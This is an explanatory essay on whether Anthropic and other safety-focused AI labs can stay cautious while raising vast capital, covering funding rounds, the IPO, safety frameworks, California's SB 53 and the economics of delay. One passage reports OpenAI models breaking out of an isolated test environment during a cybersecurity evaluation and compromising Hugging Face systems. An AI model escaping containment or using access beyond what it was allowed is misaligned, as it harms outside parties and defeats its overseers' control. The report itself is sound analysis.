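# Can safety-focused AI labs stay cautious while raising money on the promise of winning?

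## The question and the background it needs

Frontier labs are the handful of companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. Some began with the stated aim of making AI safe: OpenAI, which started as a nonprofit in 2015; Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021; and Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024. All three have since raised billions of dollars from investors who expect them to be among the winners. Can a company that has taken money on those terms still slow down, keep a product off the market or turn money away when safety calls for it? Most of the evidence concerns Anthropic and runs from a 2023 fundraising deck to the company's stock market listing in November 2026.

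### What caution means, and what it costs

Caution here means giving up speed, revenue or investment to lower the risk from a company's AI. A lab can delay training a new model, withhold a finished one, refuse a customer or an investor, or put money, staff and computing time into safety work instead of products. A speech by the chief executive expressing worry about AI does not count as caution in this sense, even if it is sincere.

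A lab that delays training falls behind if its rivals carry on, and even a few months' lag may slow its sales growth. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) calls this poor growth by Anthropic's standards and links it to a period when the company's models compared badly with those of OpenAI and others. He also mentions claims that demand dips at that time of year, so the cause isn't certain.

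Withholding a finished model has a similar disadvantage. Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude, its family of language models, in the summer of 2022, but held it back, citing a need for more safety testing and a wish not to set off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company. Anthropic didn't release Claude to the public until March 2023. Nobody knows how Claude would have fared if it had come out earlier, but by waiting, Anthropic gave up the chance to be first.

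Refusing a customer can cost a lab more than that customer's payments. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic later warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra protections in their contracts. A lab that refuses an investor faces a different risk, because the investor can put the same money into a competitor.

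Safety spending is the hardest of these for outsiders to see. When Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion funding round in May 2026, it listed safety research, more computing power and product expansion as uses for the money, but gave no breakdown. An outsider can't tell from such a list whether safety work left less money for the other uses.

### Why frontier models need so much capital

Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Answering customers' requests afterwards takes more chips, and more still with every new customer. Data centers take years to build and their owners want long contracts, so a lab has to commit to computing power well before it knows whether it will have the revenue to pay for it.

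According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), Anthropic's leases and other contracts for infrastructure and computing power will cost it $900 billion over the next several years, and $70 billion of that falls due within 12 months. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. In its May announcement, Anthropic described deals for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and the chip designer Broadcom. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

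Seventy billion dollars a year is about $190 million a day, and the bills would keep coming during a pause in training. A lab can use much of the same hardware to serve customers instead. But the company signed those contracts expecting fast growth, and a long pause would put that growth in doubt.

How badly Anthropic needs more money depends on the period considered. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reports a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Most of that loss comes from the accounting treatment of convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. As the shares become more valuable, the company has to record a larger debt to the noteholders, even though it pays out no cash. Mowshowitz reads the accounts as showing a profitable business, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of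 the year and $131 billion still on hand out of $141 billion raised. But the Associated Press stresses that Anthropic will probably use up its cash quickly, given its plans.

Both readings can be right. Before the listing, Anthropic had enough cash to survive a pause of some months, and the listing raised about $118 billion more. But the two sums together are less than a third of $800 billion. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or new investors, who will all want to see the company keeping up with its competitors.

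### Pricing a small chance of a very large prize

Investors can pay a high price for a company that they expect to fail. The reasoning is a calculation of expected value. Suppose a company has a probability *p* of being worth *V* in *t* years and will otherwise be worth nothing. If investors want a yearly return of *r* to make up for the wait and the risk, the company is worth about

*p* × *V* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

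today. Take a 5% chance of a company worth $1 trillion in ten years, and a required return of 20% a year. The expected prize is $50 billion, and discounting it over ten years leaves about $8 billion. So a fund could reasonably value the company at $8 billion while believing that it will fail 19 times out of 20. Venture capital funds live with such odds because they hold many companies at once, and one large success pays for the failures. (The sum leaves out dilution: later investors receive new shares, so an early investor's slice shrinks.)

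An investor can use the same formula to estimate how much caution costs. If a six-month delay lowers the chance of success from 5% to 4%, it reduces the company's value by a fifth, even if the company loses hardly any sales in that time.

How much a delay lowers a lab's odds of success depends on the kind of market AI turns out to be. In a winner-take-all market, whoever leads at a certain point keeps most of the profit because the others cannot catch up, so a lab that pauses at the wrong moment loses nearly everything. If several companies share the market, each earns less, but a late arrival mostly just loses a few months of sales. In *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026), Axios judged a winner-take-all market unlikely but added that momentum still matters at the margins. A lab that tells investors the winner will take all therefore also implies, intentionally or not, that slowing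 down would be ruinous.

By 2026 investors no longer treated Anthropic as a long shot. In May they valued it at $965 billion, when the company reported sales running at a little over $47 billion a year. That valuation depended on years of fast growth. Investors who buy at such a price need most of that growth to happen, and they have far more to lose from a slowdown than the backers of 2023 did.

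### Anthropic and its money

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in January 2021 after disagreements over safety and OpenAI's direction. They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, who became chief executive, and his sister Daniela, who became president. Anthropic sells Claude mainly to businesses, and its coding tool, Claude Code, has been one of its fastest-growing products.

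Anthropic's founders chose an unusual legal form, the public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must consider more than shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, lists three things the directors must balance: stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. The software developer Willison (2026) found that the 2021 version of this statement referred instead to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement."

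This form lets directors put safety ahead of profit and would help them defend that choice in court. It doesn't require them to choose safety, because the law doesn't specify how to weigh safety against profit. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only stockholders can sue over how directors weigh the two. As a further safeguard, Anthropic created a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board.

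Axios suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's stock lower because of the company's legal form. PitchBook (2026), a firm that sells data on private companies, gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 before the S-1 became public, but thought the filing could move the score to between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard.

Anthropic's founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales, according to Morley, Berger and Simmerman in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. All three advised the company on the design of the trust, so they are well informed but not neutral. This belief underlies what Anthropic calls a race to the top, in which a successful and careful company pushes its rivals to adopt better practices. It also makes the company's conduct hard to judge, because if safety depends on commercial success, almost any fundraising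 round serves the mission, and turning money down might be the less safe choice.

Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 and $580 million in April 2022, both small rounds by later standards. Of the $580 million, $500 million came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed later that year. The table starts in 2023. A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, so it measures what investors think the whole company is worth, not how much cash it has received.

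| Date | Sum raised | Valuation | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–May 2023 | $450 million | about $4.1 billion | Spark Capital, Google |
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed Venture Partners |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Iconiq, Fidelity, Lightspeed; also the Qatar Investment Authority |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC and Coatue; also MGX |
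| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia; also Amazon |
| November 2026 (listing) | about $118 billion | about $1.5 trillion | public investors; Google, Nvidia and five other business partners |

The $4.1 billion figure comes from March 2023 press reports, and Anthropic announced the completed round in May. Between that round and the next one in the table, Amazon and Google supplied most of the new capital. Amazon had invested or pledged $8 billion by the end of 2024, and Google about $3 billion by March 2025. Both companies sell computing power to Anthropic, so some of their money comes back to them as revenue. Google also competes with Anthropic.

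Anthropic priced its listing at $83 a share on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026). Two days later, it reported that the banks running the sale had used their full option to buy extra shares, which brought the total to 1.127 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The company raised about $92 billion before fees, excluding the shares sold by existing holders. The business partners paid another $26 billion for nonvoting shares.

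Sales growth explains much of the rise in Anthropic's valuation. Anthropic (2026) put its run-rate revenue, a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year, at $14 billion in February 2026, and by May the figure had passed $47 billion. The valuation was about 27 times yearly sales in February and about 20 times in May. At the listing it was about 22 times, based on third-quarter revenue. Investors were paying for rapidly growing sales, and they will expect that growth to continue.

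The language of the announcements fits this. In February Anthropic promised to build the models, products and partnerships "to lead that transition," meaning the spread of AI through business. In May Brad Gerstner of Altimeter, one of the lead investors, said that the company was in a position to "capture the enormous opportunity ahead." The Decoder's *Anthropic raises $30 billion, pushing valuation to $380 billion* identifies GIC as Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and MGX as an investment fund based in Abu Dhabi. MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority, which is also in the table, are both from Gulf monarchies, and Anthropic's leaders had to decide whether to accept such money.

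### What would count as evidence

Even startling statements about danger are weak evidence of caution. Nolan found that Anthropic devoted about 94 pages of its roughly 300-page filing to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." But companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and such warnings don't commit Anthropic to any action.

A cautious choice is better evidence when it costs the company money. To judge such a choice, it helps to know what the company would have earned otherwise and whether it had another reason to act as it did. A lab that is short of chips may withhold a model that it could not have served to many customers anyway. Refusing one customer may win the loyalty of others. The choice may still be sincere in either case, but it costs the company less, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do if caution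 meant losing a lot of money.

Another kind of evidence is a promise that a company keeps even when breaking it would benefit the company. The company must have made the promise before it knew what it would have to give up to keep it. Many safety promises are never tested in this way, so keeping them shows very little. Wording matters too, because a company can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it shortly before it falls due.

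Promises also depend on the people who made them, so it matters whether a company has any rule that its investors can't remove, which depends on who can change the rule. Morley and colleagues explain that, under the original terms of Anthropic's trust, a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, which they describe as a failsafe that protects stockholders. Since the listing, a special share has given the founders 50.1% of the general vote, so outside investors can no longer outvote them on most matters. This protects the company's caution from its shareholders only as long as the founders want to be cautious.

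## The race-to-the-top argument and its record

Anthropic published the case for its own existence in March 2023. *Core views on AI safety* is mostly about research, and explains why a company that worries about powerful AI would build it anyway. Anthropic's later writings more fully developed the other half of the argument, that a careful company can also improve its competitors. Dario Amodei restated that half in November 2026.

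### The argument, step by step

Anthropic's argument starts from a forecast. The computing power used to train the largest AI models had been growing about tenfold a year, and more computing power had reliably produced more capable models. Anthropic expected perhaps another thousandfold increase over the next five years, and put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%. Its staff wrote that they might prefer slower progress but had to prepare for what they expected. The argument therefore assumes that somebody will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.

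The next step in the argument is that nobody knows how to make such systems behave reliably, and that finding out takes experiments on very strong models. Anthropic gave several reasons for needing strong models. The most serious problems may appear only in models close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model judges and corrects its own answers against a written set of principles. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will have to come from them. In Anthropic's view, paying for access to a competitor's model isn't enough, because researchers need full control of a model to look inside it or retrain it.

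A lab with such models can influence others by publishing safety methods, adopting rules that competitors might copy, and telling governments what the newest models can do. Anthropic also thought that if safety turned out to be close to impossible, its job would be to gather the evidence, warn the world, and help it prevent the development of dangerous AI.

The 2023 essay barely discusses the money all of this requires. Amodei and Midha (2023), in *Improving AI*, were more direct that September. Midha, a venture investor, recalled Amodei telling him that Anthropic would need $500 million to get started. Amodei said that the most expensive models then cost about $100 million, and he expected models costing $1 billion the next year and several billion, perhaps even $10 billion, in 2025. Few donors could cover such costs, so a lab that wants to stay near the frontier needs investors and paying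 customers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, described a "middle way" between refusing to build AI, which he thinks may simply leave it to authoritarian powers, and building it too fast, which he considers reckless. He argued that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially.

The research reasons justify only a place near the frontier. Anthropic worried in 2023 that safety researchers would end up working on systems far behind the frontier, but a lab in third place could avoid that. The need for money pushes a lab further, because many customers will pay only for the best model. In *Anthropic*, his public notes on the company's 2023 essay, the software researcher Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive partly because it did not discuss the incentives of Anthropic's founders, funders and employees, all of whom he thought would face strong pressure to accelerate.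 He also asked why other labs would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work.

### How a careful lab is supposed to pull others up

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic gets other companies interested in its responsible practices mostly through hiring. Many of its recruits, he says, joined because the company was known for one of these practices. Whenever such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice made the difference. After a few candidates have done this, he reports, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

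It is economically plausible that hiring pressure spreads safety practices between labs. Frontier labs compete for a small number of researchers, and a lab that keeps losing them over a missing safety practice has a business reason to adopt it. That reason is much weaker when the practice is expensive. Publishing a policy costs little compared with losing good staff, while holding back a finished model for six months could cost far more. Hiring pressure should therefore probably spread cheap practices more easily than expensive ones.

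Amodei doesn't name any practice or company in this account, so outsiders can't check it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but has some doubts about the signal rivals receive. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices whatever their real motives, so rivals may misjudge what recruits care about.

Amodei also admits that the strategy has a drawback. A careful lab has more influence on its rivals when it leads, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." In a footnote he adds that a lab in second place can still have some influence. He doesn't estimate how much influence the lead adds, or how much it speeds up everyone else. His standard for judging the whole strategy is that the overall risk from AI should be lower than if Anthropic didn't exist.

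### The spread of safety frameworks

The best evidence for the argument is the spread of frontier safety frameworks, which are published rules on how a company will test its models for dangerous abilities and what protections it will add if it finds them. Anthropic issued the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) counted this as a success when it reviewed its strategy in February 2026. It wrote that both rivals had adopted similar frameworks "within a few months," although Google DeepMind's came eight months after the RSP.

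More companies then published safety frameworks. In August 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the frameworks of three companies. By March 2025, it had twelve to compare (METR, 2025). That December, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed the elements in each of the twelve. In the table, a capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger protections, and model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy.

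| Element | Frameworks with it (of 12) | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Protections on released models | 12 | none |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | none |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
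| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

All twelve companies described protections and oversight. Fewer set out conditions for stopping, the part most likely to cost them money. Hiring pressure would produce roughly this pattern, but so would a desire merely to look responsible.

At least one costlier practice has also spread. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards on its strongest models, including filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Such filters use computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. Anthropic says that some other companies have since introduced similar filters.

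The quality of the frameworks varies a lot. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades companies on safety. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) found a substantial gap between the top three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a lower tier that included xAI, Meta and several Chinese developers. By July 2026 Meta and xAI had also published fuller frameworks, but the institute judged in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that companies' frameworks in general "have weak teeth." Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions.

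### Imitation or a common cause

Anthropic was the first company to adopt a safety policy of this kind, but its rivals may not have been copying it. METR introduced the concept in 2023, before any company had such a policy, so Anthropic and its rivals may all have drawn on METR's proposal. The UK government was also gathering companies' safety policies around its AI summit that autumn, and listed those of seven companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

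Governments probably had even more influence on the later frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more companies joined them afterwards. Most of the later frameworks came out around the time of the Paris summit. Companies that had publicly promised a framework by a set date would probably have published something even if Anthropic had never existed. But METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

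The contents of the frameworks are better evidence of imitation than their dates. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, that many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Anthropic may also have influenced what governments asked for in Seoul, since by then it had shown that a company could adopt such a policy and still compete. I think it would go too far to credit Anthropic with the idea, but it probably led other companies to adopt it sooner, though nobody can say how much sooner.

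OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows that safety measures with a common cause can look like imitation. That summer, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 18, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead and that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. OpenAI's own accident explains these changes better than Anthropic's example does.

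OpenAI had already described its August measures as pacing when Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier came out in September. Its later use of the same phrase in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* therefore doesn't show that it was following Anthropic. OpenAI also proposed a norm of its own in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before a lab continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

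### From company policy to law

The influence of company frameworks on the law is easier to trace. In *SB 53* (2025), which the governor signed that September, the California Legislature found that the major developers had already established frameworks as "an industry best practice," but that not all of them reported enough. The law requires the largest developers to publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. It covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. In the press release *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, describes the bill as codifying the companies' voluntary commitments.

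Anthropic deserves only part of the credit for this law. The legislature referred to the industry as a whole, and the bill also drew on an expert group the governor set up after vetoing SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill. But without working examples, lawmakers would have had a harder time arguing that companies could follow such rules and still compete. Anthropic says the frameworks also helped inform New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

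SB 53 leaves most of the substance of safety frameworks to the companies. A developer has to describe how it sets thresholds and applies protections, but the law doesn't set the thresholds itself or require anyone to pause. Breaking a commitment in a framework is now riskier, but a company can still weaken the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, it warned that without such a law, labs could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. That warning is hard to reconcile with much confidence in a purely voluntary race to the top, because the law would matter less if hiring and reputation were enough to sustain good practices.

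Anthropic's review in February 2026 was also mixed. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other labs to act together. But its models came close to thresholds, and no one could say for certain whether they had crossed them. Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same. The company also complained that governments had moved slowly and that the political climate had turned toward competitiveness and growth.

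### Loopholes can spread too

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, while keeping its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

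There is a sensible reason for the clause. If a dangerous ability is already freely available from a competitor, a lab that withholds it loses business and may protect hardly anyone. But when several labs have such clauses, the least careful of them can lower the standard for the rest. OpenAI's conditions limit how far it could follow a careless rival, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

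Anthropic had a similar clause before OpenAI did, though OpenAI's looks like a race to the bottom. Williams and Freund explain that the original RSP allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was broader. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, but Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate the risk. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) dates the second version to October 2024, six months before OpenAI's revision. If the order of events is evidence that OpenAI copied Anthropic's framework, it is also evidence that OpenAI copied the loophole. Here too, both companies may have drawn on METR, which had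 suggested this kind of flexibility in its 2023 proposal.

Anthropic's influence could also weaken other companies' promises. When it dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, Williams and Freund worried that others would use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They welcomed Anthropic's new commitment, in the same rewritten document, to try to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. By July the Future of Life Institute was asking Anthropic to reverse part of the rewrite.

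### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

Critics of Anthropic make the more basic charge that founding another frontier lab made the race faster and therefore more dangerous. Some of the evidence predates the company. Several of its founders helped discover the scaling laws, which showed how predictably models improve with more computing power, and the same team led the training of OpenAI's GPT-3. Amodei also helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, and OpenAI later used an improved version in ChatGPT. Anthropic regards this method as real safety research, and it did make models better behaved, but it also helped turn them into products that millions of people wanted to use.

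The same problem affects newer safety work. Amodei told Midha that research on the inner workings of models often suggests ways to make them better or more efficient. Anthropic tries to limit the damage by generally not publishing research meant mainly to make models more capable. In 2023 it said it had started releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By that reasoning, an earlier release would have pushed the field forward.

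Claude may have sped up ChatGPT's launch even before Claude itself was released. According to later press accounts, rumors that Anthropic was building a chatbot circulated inside OpenAI in autumn 2022, shortly before OpenAI's leaders told staff to launch one within weeks. But OpenAI already had the model and had other competitors to consider. Holding Claude back didn't prevent a race, which gives some support to Anthropic's first premise.

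Anthropic has since stopped waiting for others to go first. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its rivals on most of the common tests. Some critics say Anthropic's leaders had given early investors and staff the impression that the company would never push the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2023 essay contains no such promise, only an aim to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities, so this part of the charge depends on private conversations.

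Claude Code is a clearer example of a release that rivals responded to. Anthropic launched it as a preview in February 2025. OpenAI released a similar tool, Codex CLI, in April, and Google released Gemini CLI in June. All the labs knew that coding was a valuable market, so they would surely have built such tools eventually. But Codex CLI followed Claude Code sooner than OpenAI's framework followed the RSP. Anthropic treats the timing of that framework as evidence of its influence, so it can't reasonably dismiss similar evidence about its product launches.

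None of this shows whether Anthropic has made AI safer overall. That would require a comparison with a world in which its founders had stayed at OpenAI or set up a research institute without products. At OpenAI, they might have made the company more cautious or its models better. Amazon and Google might have put their billions into another lab. Even if someone could estimate how many months Anthropic has sped up AI development, they would still have to judge whether a set of safety frameworks and a transparency law were worth the lost time.

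Anthropic's supporters can reply that lost time mattered less in the early years. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. On this view, a somewhat faster start did little harm and put a careful company in a strong position for the period when caution matters most. But legislatures and regulators also needed time, and by Anthropic's own account governments have moved slowly.

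Amodei also denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission, and that its record "validates the overall strategy." Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, or is forced to act. His main objection is that Anthropic's standards, the "top" toward which it wants to pull the others, are still far too low for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If he is right, Anthropic could bring every rival up to its own standards and the world would still have reached superintelligence sooner, without adequate protection.

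## The 2023 fundraising deck and what its claim implies

In April 2023, a month after Anthropic published its case for building frontier models, TechCrunch obtained the company's slide deck for investors. The published case justified only a place near the frontier, but in the deck Anthropic told investors that the leading companies would soon be too far ahead for others to catch up.

### What Anthropic told investors

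Anthropic hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years, take on OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries, according to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, which quotes TechCrunch's report. The company planned to build a model, tentatively called Claude-Next, ten times as capable as the strongest AI at the time, and expected to spend $1 billion on it over the next 18 months.

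Anthropic estimated that training the model would take on the order of 10^25 operations (single arithmetic steps) and implied that it would use tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that labs train AI on. TechCrunch wrongly described this as several orders of magnitude more than the largest existing models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released the month before, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. At least in computing power, Anthropic was planning to catch up with OpenAI, not surpass it.

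In the best-known part of the deck, Anthropic forecast that "these models could begin to automate large portions of the economy." It believed that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles." This is a version of the winner-take-all premise, although the plural "companies" leaves room for more than one winner.

A lead could become permanent in a couple of ways. A lab whose models do a lot of paid work can spend the income on more computing power, train a better model and earn even more. Or models may do a growing share of AI research, so that the best model helps produce a better successor. In both cases a lab needs to be ahead when the loop starts, and the deck put that start two or three years away. An investor who believed this would have seen a six-month delay in 2025 as far worse than the same delay in 2023.

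### The dispute over Claude 3

Some people who had talked to Anthropic's leaders understood its plans differently. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came away from his dealings with Amodei believing that the company had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. A writer who discussed the plans with Amodei in October 2022 remembered them similarly. He understood that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for research, release only second-best ones, and wait for someone else to raise the standard. The first two generations of Claude fit this description, since both were weaker than GPT-4.

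When Anthropic advertised Claude 3 as better than its rivals in March 2024, it also wrote that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI toward good outcomes. Critics replied that the company was misleading people whether or not its largest model, Opus, really beat its rivals. If it did, Anthropic was doing what it had suggested it wouldn't do, and if it didn't, the advertising was wrong.

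The test results support the second possibility. On nearly every test, Anthropic compared Opus with the original GPT-4, which was then a year old. A GPT-4 Turbo model from November 2023 scored higher than Opus on every test for which both had results, and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that others had reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4 Turbo. So Claude 3 probably didn't push the frontier much, if at all. Later Claude models did, and by May 2026 the newsletter Tech Brew described Claude Opus 4.8 as leading on nearly every major benchmark.

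The deck intensified the dispute, because a company can't aim both to get too far ahead to catch and never to get meaningfully ahead. Some commentators tried to reconcile these aims by reading "anyone" in the deck as meaning only new entrants. On that reading, Anthropic could stay level with OpenAI, or slightly behind it, while both got too far ahead for start-ups such as France's Mistral to catch up.

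This reading is economically plausible. Suppose matching the leaders costs $10 billion. Once a newcomer has spent the money, the established labs may cut their prices or release a better model they had been holding back. Investors who foresee this won't fund the newcomer, and the market settles into a stable pair of companies, rather like Intel and AMD in processors. A lab could even be far ahead in private while selling only its second-best model.

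But this is a strained reading of a pitch to investors. Anthropic was asking for money to take on OpenAI, and "anyone" would normally include OpenAI. Investors also seem unlikely to have put in billions if they had understood that the company would never sell a better product than its main competitor.

Nobody has produced a written promise to hold back. Anthropic employees have said that holding back was a working priority for a time but never a commitment, and one recalled that before joining he had understood the strategy as thinking carefully about when to release models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its first public limit on its own progress, tied the pace of that progress to its safeguards and did not mention staying behind competitors. This evidence does not prove that Anthropic broke a promise. The charge that Anthropic let people keep a false impression is harder to dismiss,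 since that impression brought the company goodwill and recruits. A spoken assurance also does little to restrain a company, because nobody can say exactly what would break it.

Caution is no less risky under the newcomer reading. If the leaders of 2025 and 2026 were going to shut everyone else out, a lab that paused in those years risked being shut out too.

### What a delay costs in different markets

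A simple example shows how much depends on the winner-take-all premise. The numbers here are illustrations, not estimates.

Suppose two labs compete for all the future profit from frontier AI, and each has a 50% chance of leading. One considers a delay for safety work that would cut its chance to 30%. If the leader takes all the profit, the delay lowers that lab's expected share from 50% to 30%, so it loses 20% of the total. If the leader gets 60% and the other lab gets 40%, the lab's expected share without the delay is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 50%. With the delay, it is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46%, so the lab loses only 4% of the total.

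If there is also a 10% risk of a catastrophe that wipes out the prize for both labs, a lab that doesn't delay can expect 50% × 0.9 = 45% of the prize. In the winner-take-all market, a lab that delays can expect only 30% even if the delay removes all the risk, so on these numbers delaying always lowers its expected share. In the 60/40 market, it can expect 46% × (1 − *r*), where *r* is the remaining risk, so delaying raises its expected share only if it cuts the risk from 10% to below about 2.2%.

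The table repeats the calculation for other splits. If the leader takes a share *w* of the prize, a delay that lowers the chance of leading by 20 percentage points reduces the expected share by 0.2 × (2*w* − 1).

| Leader's share | Cost of the delay, as a share of the prize | How low the 10% risk must fall for delay to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | delay never pays |
| 80% | 12% | delay never pays |
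| 70% | 8% | delay never pays |
| 62.5% | 5% | to zero, and the lab only breaks even |
| 60% | 4% | below 2.2% |
| 55% | 2% | below 6.3% |
| 50% | nothing | any reduction pays |

Delay can be a bad bet even in a market that isn't strictly winner-take-all. Once the leader's share passes 62.5%, no safety improvement is large enough to make up for this delay. Even at 60%, the delay has to remove nearly four-fifths of the risk, which would be hard to do in a few months.

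Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on the original risk and how much the delay lowers the chance of leading. In a winner-take-all market, a short delay that lowers that chance only from 50% to 46% can be worthwhile if it cuts the risk to about 2%, as in the 60/40 case. The delay in the example lowers the chance from 50% to 30%, so it can be worthwhile in such a market only if the original risk is above 40%. The example also leaves out the ordinary cost of waiting and assumes that one lab's delay can reduce the entire risk, including the part that comes from its rival.

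But the most worrying assumption is that the lab counts a catastrophe only as lost profit. If it also counts the harm to everyone else, and values that harm at more than one and a half times the whole prize, then a delay that removes all of the risk is worth it even when the winner takes everything. A catastrophe on the scale Anthropic warns about would easily pass that threshold. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic may weigh such harm, but an investor interested only in returns has no financial reason to.

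### How a careful lab's delay can raise the total risk

A lab that cares about harm as well as money still has a reason to keep going if it believes its rival is more dangerous. For example, the risk of catastrophe might be 5% if the careful lab leads and 15% if its rival does. If each is equally likely to lead, the total risk is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 15% = 10%.

With the same delay as before, the careful lab's chance of leading falls to 30%. If the delay doesn't improve safety, the total risk rises to 12%. If it removes all of the careful lab's own risk, the total is still 0.7 × 15% = 10.5%. So even in the best case, the delay makes the world slightly less safe, because it makes the rival too likely to lead.

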